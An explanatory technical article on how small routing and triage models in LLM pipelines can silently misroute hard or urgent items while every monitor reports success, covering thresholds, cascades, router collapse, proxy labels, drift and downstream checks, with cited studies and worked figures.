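# Silent failure in automated triage: how a small routing model can send work the wrong way while the pipeline reports success

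## What automated triage does, and what makes a failure silent

Automated triage uses a fast, inexpensive model or rule to decide how much effort each item of incoming work will get. The word comes from medicine, where a triage nurse decides which patients a doctor must see at once and which can wait. In software, the items may be customer messages, insurance claims, medical scans, documents in a lawsuit or requests to a chatbot. The triage model sits at the front of the pipeline and sends items that look routine down a cheap path, such as a small language model, a template reply or automatic closure. It sends the rest down a strong path, such as a larger model, a specialist or anyone with time to look properly. Escalation means sending an item to the strong path.

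A triage model's mistake is hard to notice when it sends a difficult or urgent item down the path meant for routine ones, because that path still produces a result. The software logs the result, closes the item and counts it as done.

### Why a small model goes first

Operators usually use automated triage to save money. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes how using one powerful large language model (LLM) for every request wastes money on simple requests, while using only a small one fails on complex requests.

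The savings can be large. In August 2026 NVIDIA published results for NeMo Switchyard, its open-source library for routing requests among models. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, had run a suite of 145 multi-step tasks five times, sending work to a cheap model first and keeping a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in reserve. Only 7% of calls went to the frontier model, and the run cost 74% less than using the frontier model alone. Accuracy fell by about six points, or roughly nine tasks in 145. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. LangChain could measure the loss of accuracy because test tasks come with a way to score them. An operator who made the same change on live work would see the saving on the next invoice but would have no comparable figure for the extra failures.

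Triage also adds expense and delay. In LangChain's test, a second model read the cheap model's output after each turn to decide whether to escalate. The second model accounted for up to 21.2% of the total cost, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*. It also added about 700 milliseconds of delay, and LangChain advises against the tool for short or time-critical work. In other cases, triage can save time by sending work to a faster model. Boomi, an integration software company, sent 59% of its traffic in one evaluation to a specialised model that ran five times faster, according to NVIDIA's account in IT Brief New Zealand.

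When the strong path is a person, high volume makes triage necessary. At five minutes an item, 100,000 items a day would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If a triage model escalates 6,700 of them, about 70 people are enough.

### One item, from arrival to closure

Suppose a customer writes to her bank that she does not recognise a payment on her statement. In the last line she adds that her phone lost its signal yesterday. A fraud specialist would connect the two facts, because thieves sometimes take over a phone number to intercept a bank's security codes.

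The intake software stores the message and gives it a number. The triage model reads the text and returns a score of 0.12, its estimated probability that the message needs a specialist. A line of code compares the score with a threshold of 0.5 and selects the cheap path. A dispatcher puts the message in that path's queue, where a small language model writes a polite reply about how to dispute a payment. The pipeline sends the reply, waits two days for an answer and closes the case.

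Every program in this chain worked as designed, and the records will be complete. NVIDIA's reference server for Switchyard, for example, logs the selected model, the rationale for the decision, the tokens used, the delay and the outcome of each call. A misrouted item can have a complete log entry, just like a correctly routed one. Recording whether the choice was right would require another field, and someone would have to look at the item again to fill it in.

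### Routers and cascades

The two main triage arrangements differ in when they choose an item's path. A router chooses before any answer exists, using only the incoming item and stored information about the available models, such as price and specialisation. (Engineers also use "router" loosely for any triage model.) In a cascade, the small model answers first. A check then estimates the answer's quality, from the small model's confidence or another model's assessment, and passes the item on if the answer seems insufficient.

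A router uses less compute on hard items because it sends them straight to the strong path. A cascade has to make a failed attempt before it escalates, but it decides with more information. A router misses hard items that look easy, while a cascade misses items where the small model's wrong answer looks good.

Switchyard includes both designs. Its LLM classifier chooses a model based on the request and keeps the whole session on that model. This avoids reclassifying every turn, but one wrong choice at the start can leave a long conversation on the wrong model. The library's escalation router, which LangChain tested, starts every conversation on the cheaper model and moves it to a more expensive one when the judge detects sustained difficulty. Moslem and Kelleher report that production systems often combine routing and cascading, so a single item may pass through several decision points, each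 of which can send it the wrong way.

The best-known router was in ChatGPT. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was a set of weaker and stronger models with a router choosing among them, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI later withdrew part of this system. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December 2025, people on the free plan and on Go, a low-priced plan, would get the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. According to a later OpenAI help page, the fast setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to a stronger model for complex requests, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety.

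Even with switching turned on, users could not always tell which path a request had taken. OpenAI noted that in the GPT-5.5 version, ChatGPT might show no sign of the reasoning model's work when that work was brief.

A router may escalate an item because it is difficult or because it is urgent. In 2025 OpenAI used its router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 it began sending them to the fast model instead. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had enabled the fast model to handle these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and it answered sooner. An item needs the strong path when the cheap path would handle it badly or too late, so upgrading or downgrading either path can change the correct route for the same item.

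### The four outcomes of a routing decision

Triage has four possible outcomes, because an item may or may not need the strong path and the triage model may or may not escalate it. For example, a pipeline might receive 100,000 items a day, of which 2,000 need the strong path. Its triage model might escalate 1,800 of those 2,000, along with 4,900 routine items.

| | Needs the strong path | Routine | Total |
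|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,800 correct escalations | 4,900 needless escalations | 6,700 |
| Sent down the cheap path | 200 misses | 93,100 correctly set aside | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A miss is an item that needed the strong path but that the triage model sent down the cheap one. Doctors call this under-triage. A needless escalation is a routine item that the model sent down the strong path, which doctors call over-triage. Recall is the share of items needing the strong path that the model escalated, in this case 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%.

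The 93,300 items on the cheap path form the set-aside pile, which nobody normally checks. Its residual rate is the share of the pile that was missed, which is 200 in 93,300, or about 0.21%. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for litigation call this rate elusion.

Recall and the residual rate describe the same 200 items but leave very different impressions. A manager who hears that the pipeline mishandles one serious case in ten will probably want to act, but may be content to hear that only one item in 467 of the set-aside pile is wrong. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because this triage model routes 94.9% of items correctly, while a model that never escalated anything would score 98%.

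Needless escalations make up 4,900 of the 6,700 items on the strong path, so specialists see them often and can complain. The 200 misses go unnoticed because nobody reviews the items that were not escalated. This also makes recall hard to measure, since outside a worked example nobody knows the total number of items that needed the strong path, which is 2,000 here.

### Crashes, gray failures and silent failures

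If the triage model crashes, work stops, the queue grows, requests return errors, and monitoring software alerts the engineer on duty. A miss has none of these effects. It is a silent failure, meaning that every automatic indicator still shows normal operation.

Engineers of large computer systems met a version of this problem well before language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe faults that the service's own failure detectors did not register. A detector may rely on a heartbeat, a small signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the part of a server that handles requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, the detector counts the server as healthy while its clients get no service. In a similar Azure incident, some virtual machines, the simulated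 computers that cloud companies rent out, had severe network trouble. Their heartbeats travelled over a local channel instead of the external network, so the detector did not register the fault. Recovery began only after a customer reported the problem.

Huang and colleagues define gray failure as a state in which at least one application detects that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports that it is healthy. If both detect the problem, it is an ordinary crash and repair follows. If only the observer detects it, engineers have an early warning. If neither does, Huang and colleagues don't count it as a failure. They say from experience that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. Li and Huang (2024) were still making the case seven years later in a conference talk, *Gray Failure*.

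A misrouted item fits this scheme only partly. The pipeline's dashboards correspond to the detector, and the bank's customer corresponds to the application. If she finds her account empty and telephones the bank, the case is fully a gray failure. But many people affected by a miss never learn of it. They get a plausible reply, assume the matter is closed and have no way of knowing what a specialist would have done. Under the scheme, such a case would count as "no failure", although harm was done. For triage, then, silent failure has to include misses that nobody has noticed.

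Misses also differ from gray failures in how they develop over time. Huang and colleagues say that gray failures tend to get worse until the system goes down and the detector registers the problem. Their example is a memory leak, in which a program slowly uses up a machine's memory. Misses do not strain the system in this way. A pipeline can close 200 items wrongly every day for years with no effect on its speed or its error rate, so operators cannot count on an eventual breakdown to reveal the fault.

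*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, preprint, July 2026) applies the idea to language-model gateways, the software that passes requests and answers between an application and several model providers. It divides gateway failures into loud and silent. A loud failure produces a signal in standard monitoring, such as an error code, a crashed process or a health check that times out. A silent failure returns HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and passes every standard health check, but the content is wrong. One of the paper's examples, a gateway that substitutes a cheaper variant of a model, is very close to a miss in triage.

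In one of their silent cases, simultaneous conversations overwrote one another's history in a shared store, so a model received fragments of other people's exchanges. Their measure of continuity was near perfect with five sessions at once and fell to about 28% with 100, yet every request returned the success code. They found the fault only because they were already scoring the content of the answers. It arose in their own test equipment rather than in a commercial service.

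The distinction is useful, but the evidence behind it is thin. The catalogue has five entries, three loud and two silent. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway and lists quality monitoring among its features on its product page, *One API. Every LLM*. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary monitoring falls short. They argue that the most severe failures are silent because engineers fix what their alarms catch and leave the rest. That is plausible, but five cases cannot establish it, and one of the loud failures locked users out until somebody reset a counter by hand. The catalogue also has a category for failures in the model's own behaviour, where a wrong decision by a triage model would belong, but it is empty because Pandey and Singh found no report that met their standard of proof. They take this as a sign that such failures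 are hard to document, but it does not show how common they are.

### Wrong judgements and faulty plumbing

The message about the lost phone signal was misrouted because the triage model gave it a low score, but it could have been misrouted even with a high one. Suppose the model returns 0.91 and the code selects the fraud team, but a colleague renamed that team's queue last week and the dispatcher sends anything with an unknown destination down the cheap path. Or suppose the model takes too long to respond, and the software falls back on the cheap path to avoid a delay. In both cases the fault is in the code and settings that carry out the decision. Anthropic had a fault of this kind in 2025, when some requests reached servers configured for a different type of request.

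The two kinds of fault look alike from outside. Goldman reported that after the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI announced it had fixed "buggy routing", which could mean either kind. People who use a chatbot can compare today's answers with last week's and complain when they get worse, but the bank's customer sees only one reply and has nothing to compare it with.

The two faults need different checks. Engineers can find wrong judgements by running the triage model on items whose correct route they know, but a test that stops at the score won't reveal a dead queue. They can find a dead queue by comparing the path chosen for each item with the path it took, though this check misses wrong judgements that the pipeline carried out as instructed. Suppose a plumbing fault in the pipeline with 100,000 items diverts a tenth of all escalated items, routine and serious alike, to the path for unescalated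 items. Only 1,620 of the 2,000 serious items now reach the right path. Recall falls from 90% to 81% and daily misses rise from 200 to 380, while the triage model still scores 90% when tested by itself.

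## How the triage model decides, and how it comes to decide wrongly

The model can miss an item because it scores the item too low, or because the threshold is too high given how much harm a miss causes. The threshold is easy to overlook because much classification software sets it to 0.5 by default, which is rarely the right value for triage.

### What a miss costs decides the threshold

Let p be the probability that an item needs the strong path, C_e the cost of a needless escalation and C_m the cost of a miss. If the pipeline escalates the item, it wastes C_e with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_e. If it sends the item down the cheap path, the expected loss is p × C_m. Escalation is the better choice when

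p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_e

which rearranges to

p > C_e / (C_e + C_m).

The threshold for escalating is one half if a miss and a needless escalation are equally bad, and 1/51, or about 2%, if a miss is 50 times as bad.

The bank in the earlier example used a threshold of 0.5, which would be correct only if wasting five minutes of a specialist's time were as bad as overlooking a theft. Its triage model gave the message about the lost phone signal a score of 0.12. If the wasted time counts as a loss of 1 and the overlooked theft as a loss of 50, the expected loss was 0.88 for escalating the message and 6 for not escalating it. The bank should have escalated the message even with that score.

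When the threshold is low, small errors in the score matter. Suppose an item has a true risk of 4% but the model scores it at 1%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the pipeline doesn't escalate the item. Its expected loss is then 2, compared with 0.96 if the pipeline had escalated it. The model is wrong by only three percentage points, but a score of 1% looks like near certainty that the item is routine. An engineer who reviews only items with scores near the middle of the scale will never see it.

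Many operators set the threshold to match the number of items their specialists can handle, without deciding how serious a miss is. The threshold still implies a trade-off between misses and escalations. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, capping the share of escalated items is equivalent to setting some fixed penalty per escalation. A manager who cuts the specialist team in half is therefore treating a miss as less serious than before, perhaps without meaning to.

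### When a cascade should escalate

The cost rule assumes that the strong path will handle the item properly. In a cascade that assumption can fail, because some items defeat both models. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best possible rule for this case. The cascade should pass an item x to the larger model when

P(larger model is right on x) − P(small model is right on x) > c

where c is the cost of calling the larger model, measured on a scale where one wrong answer costs 1.

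Suppose c is 0.05, or five percentage points. The small model might have a 60% chance of answering a question about a contract correctly, and the larger model 95%. The gain of 35 points is greater than c, so the cascade should escalate the question. On a badly smudged scan, the chances might be 25% and 27%, and the gain of two points is too small to justify escalating. A cascade that uses only the small model's confidence will wrongly escalate the scan before the contract question, because 25% is lower than 60%.

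Cascades commonly use the small model's confidence anyway, because measuring the larger model's confidence would mean running it, which would remove the saving. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this shortcut loses nothing if items fall in the same order whether they are ranked by the small model's chance of being right or by the difference between the two models' chances. This is true, for instance, when the larger model is equally reliable on every item.

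They also used image classifiers to test three situations in which the shortcut fails. In one, the larger model was a specialist, trained on every dog picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but on only 4% or 2% of the other pictures. A rule based on the small model's confidence alone sent the larger model photographs of other things, which it classified badly. A rule that also used the larger model's confidence sent it mostly dogs and improved accuracy. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, the two rules did about equally well.

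Mislabelled training data caused a different kind of waste. The researchers randomly labelled the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, so neither model could learn those classes. The small model had low confidence on images from those classes, so the cascade used its budget to pass them to a larger model that could not classify them either. In the remaining experiment, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, while the test set contained all classes equally. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence was a poor predictor of where the larger model would do better.

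On a fixed budget, this waste causes misses, because every item that the cascade escalates and the larger model still gets wrong takes the place of one the larger model would have got right.

Jitkrittum and colleagues propose training a small extra network to predict, from the small model's output alone, when the larger model would do better. The extra network improved accuracy in all three situations, although in one configuration it fit its training images too closely and did poorly on new ones. They did not test language models.

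Another approach is to give the small model an extra round of training, as Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) do in *I Know What I Don't Know*. The training raises the model's confidence on examples it gets right and pushes it towards giving every possible answer the same probability on examples it gets wrong, so that its confidence falls and the cascade escalates. They report better escalation decisions on image, language and mixed tasks. The method assumes that the larger model never fails where the small one succeeds, which rules out small specialist models. It also depends on mistakes made during training, so the small model can still be confidently wrong about a kind of item it hasn't seen.

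### Routers that learn never to escalate

A router learns from past items which ones need more effort. If most past items were routine, it may learn to treat everything as routine. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) describes in detail how this happens.

Four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, answered 51,689 questions from six public test sets. A copy of the second-largest model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2. The correct route for a question was the smallest model that scored 2.

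The routing experiment used only Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, with 12,000 items for training and 3,000 for testing. It compared three routers with a rule that always chose the smallest model. The first router was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which received features such as the request's length and punctuation and whether it contained a question word. The second was a small neural network that received the same features. The third was DistilBERT, a compact language model that read the text itself. The study also included several control experiments.

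| Router or control | Accuracy | Recall for the three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the smallest model | 79.3% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Logistic regression | 79.27% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Small neural network | 79.30% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| DistilBERT | 79.40% | 0%, 3.6%, 0% |
| Random numbers in place of features | 79.30% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Shuffled training labels | 79.30% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Balanced training | 41.6% | 13.3%, 9.3%, 54.8% |

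All three routers had learned little more than the most common label. The logistic regression did no better with real features than with random numbers. Shuffling the labels, which destroys any link between a request and its correct route, did not change the accuracy.

The 79.3% figure is the share of Alpaca items for which the smallest model was the correct route. At one point Garg and Sagtani describe it as the share of all questions in the study that at least one model could answer, but their counts give 26,016 out of about 42,900, or 60.7%. The 79.3% therefore applies only to Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, and a pipeline with a different mix of work would have a different baseline.

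The balanced control gave the rare labels as much total weight in training as the common one. Accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router began to use every model. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable once the training takes costs into account, but their results support this only weakly. Recall averaged about 31% across the four models, compared with 25% for a router that ignored the request. The reported final training loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.484, which is worse than the 1.386 a router would score by giving each model an equal chance every time. The features seem to contain a little information about the correct route, but not enough for a useful router.

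Garg and Sagtani count 621 cases in which the router sent a hard question to the smallest model and one case of the opposite mistake. They give these numbers while discussing MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but the numbers fit the Alpaca test. In that test, 79.3% of the 3,000 items did not need a larger model, which leaves 621 that did. Making 622 errors on 3,000 items also gives an accuracy of 79.27%, exactly the figure for the logistic regression. If the numbers do come from the Alpaca test, this router missed every item that needed a larger model.

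The router scored 39.2% on MedQA, down from 78.7% on Alpaca. Sending every MedQA question to the smallest model would give roughly the same result, since that model answered 38.1% correctly according to the grading model and 42.9% according to the answer key. A router that always makes the same choice has no routing skill, so the drop doesn't show that it became worse at routing medical questions. The largest model answered 83.3% correctly. One question asked which supplement to give a five-day-old breastfed boy, and the smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

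In the pipeline with 100,000 items a day, never escalating also gives higher accuracy than the useful triage model. With costs of 1 and 50, the order is reversed:

| Policy | Accuracy | Needless escalations | Misses | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 98% | 0 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Escalate everything | 2% | 98,000 | 0 | 98,000 |
| The triage model | 94.9% | 4,900 | 200 | 14,900 |

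Escalating nothing is the most accurate of these three policies, but also the most expensive. Even escalating everything costs slightly less, although it is wrong 98 times in 100.

A router that chooses the more probable of two routes is using a threshold of 50%. When only 2% of items are serious, an item passes that threshold only if its features are more than 49 times as common among serious items as among routine ones. If the threshold were 2%, features about equally common in both groups would be enough. A router that never escalates may therefore still rank items in a useful order, and lowering its threshold may be enough to fix the problem.

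Standard calibration checks won't reveal the problem either. A model is calibrated if, among the items it scores at 20%, about 20% need the strong path. Garg and Sagtani report an average calibration error of only 1.2 percentage points for the logistic regression. But a model that gave every item the same score, equal to the overall share of serious items, would be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to separate serious items from the rest.

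The experiment shows that a router can have respectable accuracy and a miss rate of 100%. It covers only one family of models with their reasoning mode turned off, one training set and fairly crude features, so we can't conclude from it that routers generally collapse in this way.

### Routers that escalate too much

Other small routers make the opposite mistake. In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a router with 1.7 billion parameters that chose between two ways of answering questions about long documents. One was to search the document for relevant passages and give the answering model only those. The other, which takes more compute, was to have the answering model read the whole document. The router chose based on the question, the document's title, type and length, and a short extract from its opening.

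Before special training, 74.3% of this router's errors were wrong choices of the costly path. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, the router chose the costly path for 34% of questions, and 60% of its choices were correct. It would have been correct 69% of the time if it had never chosen that path. Chen and colleagues then trained the router on the written reasoning of much larger models, keeping only the examples that ended in the right choice. After that, it chose the costly path for 21.5% of questions, and its accuracy rose to 73%.

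Reading the whole document took more compute and gave worse answers on average in this test. On a four-point scale, the answering model scored 2.98 when it always read the whole document and 3.13 when it always used the selected passages. An operator can't assume that the path using more compute is better for every item, which is also why the cascade rule compares both models' chances of being right.

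The difference from the collapsed routers probably comes from how the two teams built their models. Garg and Sagtani trained theirs on labels in which one answer dominated, while Chen and colleagues started with a general-purpose model and gave it written guidelines.

Trained routers can also escalate too often. Moslem and Kelleher describe work by Lai and Ye (2026) on routers that predict a quality score for each model and pick the best one the budget allows. As the budget grows, these routers increasingly choose the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would do. The predicted scores are often nearly tied, so a small error can change the choice. Lai and Ye call this shift toward the most expensive model "routing collapse", but Garg and Sagtani use the same name for collapse onto the cheapest model.

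### Surface cues and proxy targets

A router can also go wrong by learning a proxy for the need for the strong path, and length is a common one. Hard requests are often long, so a router can do reasonably well in testing by treating short messages as easy. It may then misroute a short message that needs the strong path, such as a customer's "Chest feels tight, is that the new tablets?"

Garg and Sagtani found that their routers' scores varied little and that length contributed most to that variation. They describe this as triage by length instead of difficulty. Relying on length had no practical effect in their case, since accuracy stayed the same when the length features were removed. In a router that does escalate, relying on length would determine which items the pipeline misses.

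Subject matter can cause routing errors in the same way. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark in which routers trained on human preferences sorted requests by category, sending some attempts to bypass safety rules to weaker, less safe models while reserving the strongest model for requests that were already simple. Moslem and Kelleher also warn that misses may affect some users more than others. If hard requests are more common in under-represented languages, specialised fields or non-standard writing, a router that prefers small models to save money will give those users worse answers, even if no one intended this.

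Sometimes the triage model errs because of the label it was trained to predict. Nobody can directly record whether an item needed the strong path, so engineers train the model to predict a proxy target, which is something they can record, such as whether a customer complained, whether a specialist changed the outcome or how much the case cost. A model can predict the proxy very well and still send the wrong items down the cheap path.

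*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm used in American health care to help select patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted cost well, so a test of its accuracy on cost would not have revealed the problem.

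Language-model routers also often learn from a proxy, the grades another model gives to answers. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the grading model used by Garg and Sagtani gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, but 82.1% of the answers that could be checked matched the answer key. A length limit had also cut off 65% of the answers on this exam. Moving from the smallest model to the largest gained 15.9 points by the grades and 28.9 by the answer key, so a router trained on those grades would learn that escalation helps about half as much as it does. Alpaca has no answer key, so there is no way to tell how much errors in the grades affected the three routers in the experiment.

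### When the items or the models change

A router can get worse without anyone touching it, because the incoming requests can change. Moslem and Kelleher list this as one of the main ways routers fail, and they found few studies that test for it. The bank's triage model may have learned from messages sent in years when thieves mostly stole cards. If thieves switch to taking over phone numbers, serious messages will contain words that the model associates with routine technical complaints. The model will give these messages low scores and will have no way to mark them as unfamiliar.

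The correct route can also change while the messages stay the same. A router learns what a particular small model can and cannot do. If the provider replaces that model with one that is better at arithmetic and worse at German, the router will keep escalating arithmetic and sending German letters to the small model. Moslem and Kelleher call this staleness. Some newer routers reduce it by testing each new model on sample requests and using the results without retraining. That helps only if someone notices that the model has changed, and a provider may update a model without changing its name.

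People can also manipulate a router on purpose, by wording or altering a request so that it takes a different path.

### How much routing gains on unfamiliar requests

Researchers disagree about how well a router still performs after such changes, partly because they divide their data differently. Splitting questions at random puts the same kinds of question in both the training and test sets, whereas keeping a whole subject out of training and testing on it makes the router deal with something new.

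The most favourable results come from *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at NVIDIA, which publishes Switchyard. Most routers examine only the text of a request. This one runs the request through an open model and reads that model's internal activity before it writes anything, then estimates how likely each candidate model is to answer correctly. In a pool of 11 leading models, the best single model answered 65.4% of the questions correctly. The router improved on that by 10.9 points and cost 74.3% less than the most expensive model. In a pool of nine models of mixed size, where every model answered more than half of the questions correctly, the gain was only 1.2 points. Four of the five text-based routers tested did worse than the best single model in that pool, although they also cost less to run.

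Those results come from random splits. Varshney and colleagues also tried two harder tests. A router trained on science and technical questions scored only 0.74 points lower on the humanities and social sciences than one trained on everything. When they removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, from training and tested on it, accuracy fell by 11.43 points. Their router gave a higher score to a question that a model got right than to one the model got wrong about 64% of the time, compared with no more than 55% for the text-based routers and 50% for chance.

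Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, are more sceptical. They studied safety routers, which try to send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. They mainly used the responses of 44 models to 393 requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. They argue that many comparisons between routers and single models are unfair to routers, because researchers choose the best single model after seeing the test results, which no operator can do. So they added a second comparison, with a single model chosen using only the training data.

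The router beat even the single model chosen in hindsight when requests were split at random between training and testing, but never when whole categories of request were kept out of training. In pools of five models, the single model chosen in advance gave harmful answers to 16.2% of requests, the router to 13.9% and the single model chosen in hindsight to 6.5%. None of the router's 2.3-point gain over the model chosen in advance came from reading the requests. After tuning, the router sent every request in the unfamiliar category to the same model, which was slightly better than the one chosen in advance. Its ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones had fallen from 86% to 65% on the same scale, where 50% is a coin toss.

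Bhatti and Vaddina found much weaker effects on some other safety benchmarks. On one that tests AI agents, a single model was already so safe that a perfect router could have prevented harm in only one or two cases in a hundred. On LLMRouterBench, the accuracy benchmark from which Varshney and colleagues took two of their three pools, choosing the single model in hindsight made no difference when all 20 models were available. The criticism of unfair comparisons therefore matters mainly for safety routing.

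The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found clear gains when the test requests resembled the training requests, and both found that the router lost much of its skill on some new kinds of request. Testing a triage model on a random sample of last year's items shows how it performs on last year's kinds of work. Leaving one product, region or type of fraud out of training, then testing on it, gives a better idea of how the model will handle new kinds.

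### Setting the threshold from known cases

One way to address all these errors is to stop treating the score as a probability and set the threshold using cases whose correct route is known. Conformal risk control, a statistical method published by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2022, does this with a guarantee that holds for any score, however poor.

For triage, the operator collects n items that truly needed the strong path and runs the triage model on them. For a threshold t, let m(t) be the number of these items that score below t and would have been missed. To keep the expected miss rate at or below a target α, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

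(m(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next serious item as a miss, in case the known ones happened to be easy. With 199 known serious items and a target of 5%, the condition becomes (m(t) + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.05, so at most 9 of them may fall below the threshold. With 19 known items, none may fall below it. With fewer than 19, no threshold can meet the target, and the pipeline has to escalate everything.

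Finding the known serious cases takes the most work. If 2% of items are serious, the operator would have to check about 10,000 randomly chosen items to find 199 of them. Serious cases that specialists have already handled are a biased sample, since nearly all of them reached a specialist because the triage model gave them high scores. A threshold based on them would look safe because the sample leaves out most of the serious cases that the model scored too low.

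The guarantee limits the miss rate but not how many items must be escalated to achieve it. If the scores contain no information, as with a collapsed router, the only way to catch 95% of serious items is to escalate about 95% of everything. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the miss rate could be 2% for English messages and 30% for Polish ones and still meet a 5% target overall.

The method's most important assumption is that future serious items will resemble those in the calibration set. More exactly, a new item must be as likely as any old one to have appeared at any position in the sequence. Drift breaks this assumption. Suppose the bank sets its threshold for a 5% miss rate, and a new kind of fraud then grows to a quarter of all serious cases, with 60% of the new cases scoring below the threshold. The overall miss rate becomes 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60%, or 18.75%, but the bank's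 calculation on its old cases will still give 5%.

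## How a wrong route passes downstream as a normal result

Once the triage model labels an item as routine, every later stage works from that label. The later stages' own checks are for broken output, slow responses and lost messages, so an item on the wrong path can pass all of them.

### What each stage checks

The bank customer's message about an unrecognised payment and a lost phone signal scored 0.12 and went down the cheap path. In a typical pipeline it would then meet checks like these:

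| Stage | What the software checks | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Is the route on the permitted list? | "Routine" is on the list |
| Hand-over | Did the next queue accept the message? | Yes, with a success code, in 40 milliseconds |
| Answer | Does the reply have the right format and length? | Yes, a polite paragraph on disputing a payment |
| Closure | Has the customer written back within two days? | No, so the case closes |
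| Daily count | How many cases closed, and how many errors occurred? | One more closed case and no error |

None of these checks determines whether the message belonged on the cheap path. A stage would need the original text and better judgement than the triage model's to do that. The operator installed the triage model to avoid paying for that better judgement on every item.

Developers often write checks that fail to test what matters. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model and act on its reply. In 48% of them, the model's output could decide what the program did next or run as code, and 73% of those outputs never reached a person. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every requirement that the researchers considered necessary. An AI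 agent drew up those requirements without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked them, so the 5.3% depends partly on how demanding the list was.

A label can pass its check even when the model could not read the item. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency and has not been used with patients. A copy of the model without its tokenizer, which converts text into units the model can process, loaded without an error. It then returned well-formed probabilities that reflected how common each label was, regardless of the message.

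The small model that receives the misrouted request also gives little warning. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested how well models could estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before starting it. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points on one benchmark and 41 on a harder one. The much larger GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 and 15 points. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models cannot answer, they seldom cite their own lack of ability and tend to cite missing documents or an ambiguous question instead. The bank's small model would probably write an equally confident reply whether or not it could recognise the theft of a phone number.

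### What a better strong path can recover

Let r be the triage model's recall, s the strong path's success rate on the hard items it receives, and c the cheap path's success rate on the misses. Overall success on hard items is then

r × s + (1 − r) × c.

If recall is 90%, the strong path succeeds on 95% of the items it receives, and the cheap path succeeds on 40% of the misses, the success rate on serious items is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%. In the pipeline with 2,000 serious items a day, the strong path fails on 90 of its 1,800 and the cheap path fails on 120 of its 200, for a total of 210 failures. The misses are a tenth of the serious items but account for 57% of the failures.

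An operator who sees too many failures may buy a better model for the strong path. That helps less than one might expect:

| Change | Success on hard items |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| Strong path rises from 95% to 99% | 93.1% |
| Strong path becomes perfect | 94.0% |
| Recall rises from 90% to 99% | 94.5% |
| Recall falls from 90% to 81% | 84.6% |

Raising the strong path to 99% adds 3.6 points, because only 90% of hard items reach it. Even a perfect strong path leaves six failures in every 100. The bottom row shows the plumbing fault described earlier.

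The formula's inputs are hard to get. Nobody routinely scores the misses, so the operator has to guess c. The strong path might also do worse on the items the triage model now misses than on those it already catches. If the strong path succeeded on only 70% of the newly caught items, raising recall to 99% would add 2.7 points instead of 5.

### Unreadable replies that become "routine"

Triage models sometimes return a reply that the code cannot interpret, such as half a sentence or a label that isn't on the list. The code still has to send the item somewhere, and a developer who wants the pipeline to keep running may choose the most common route as the default.

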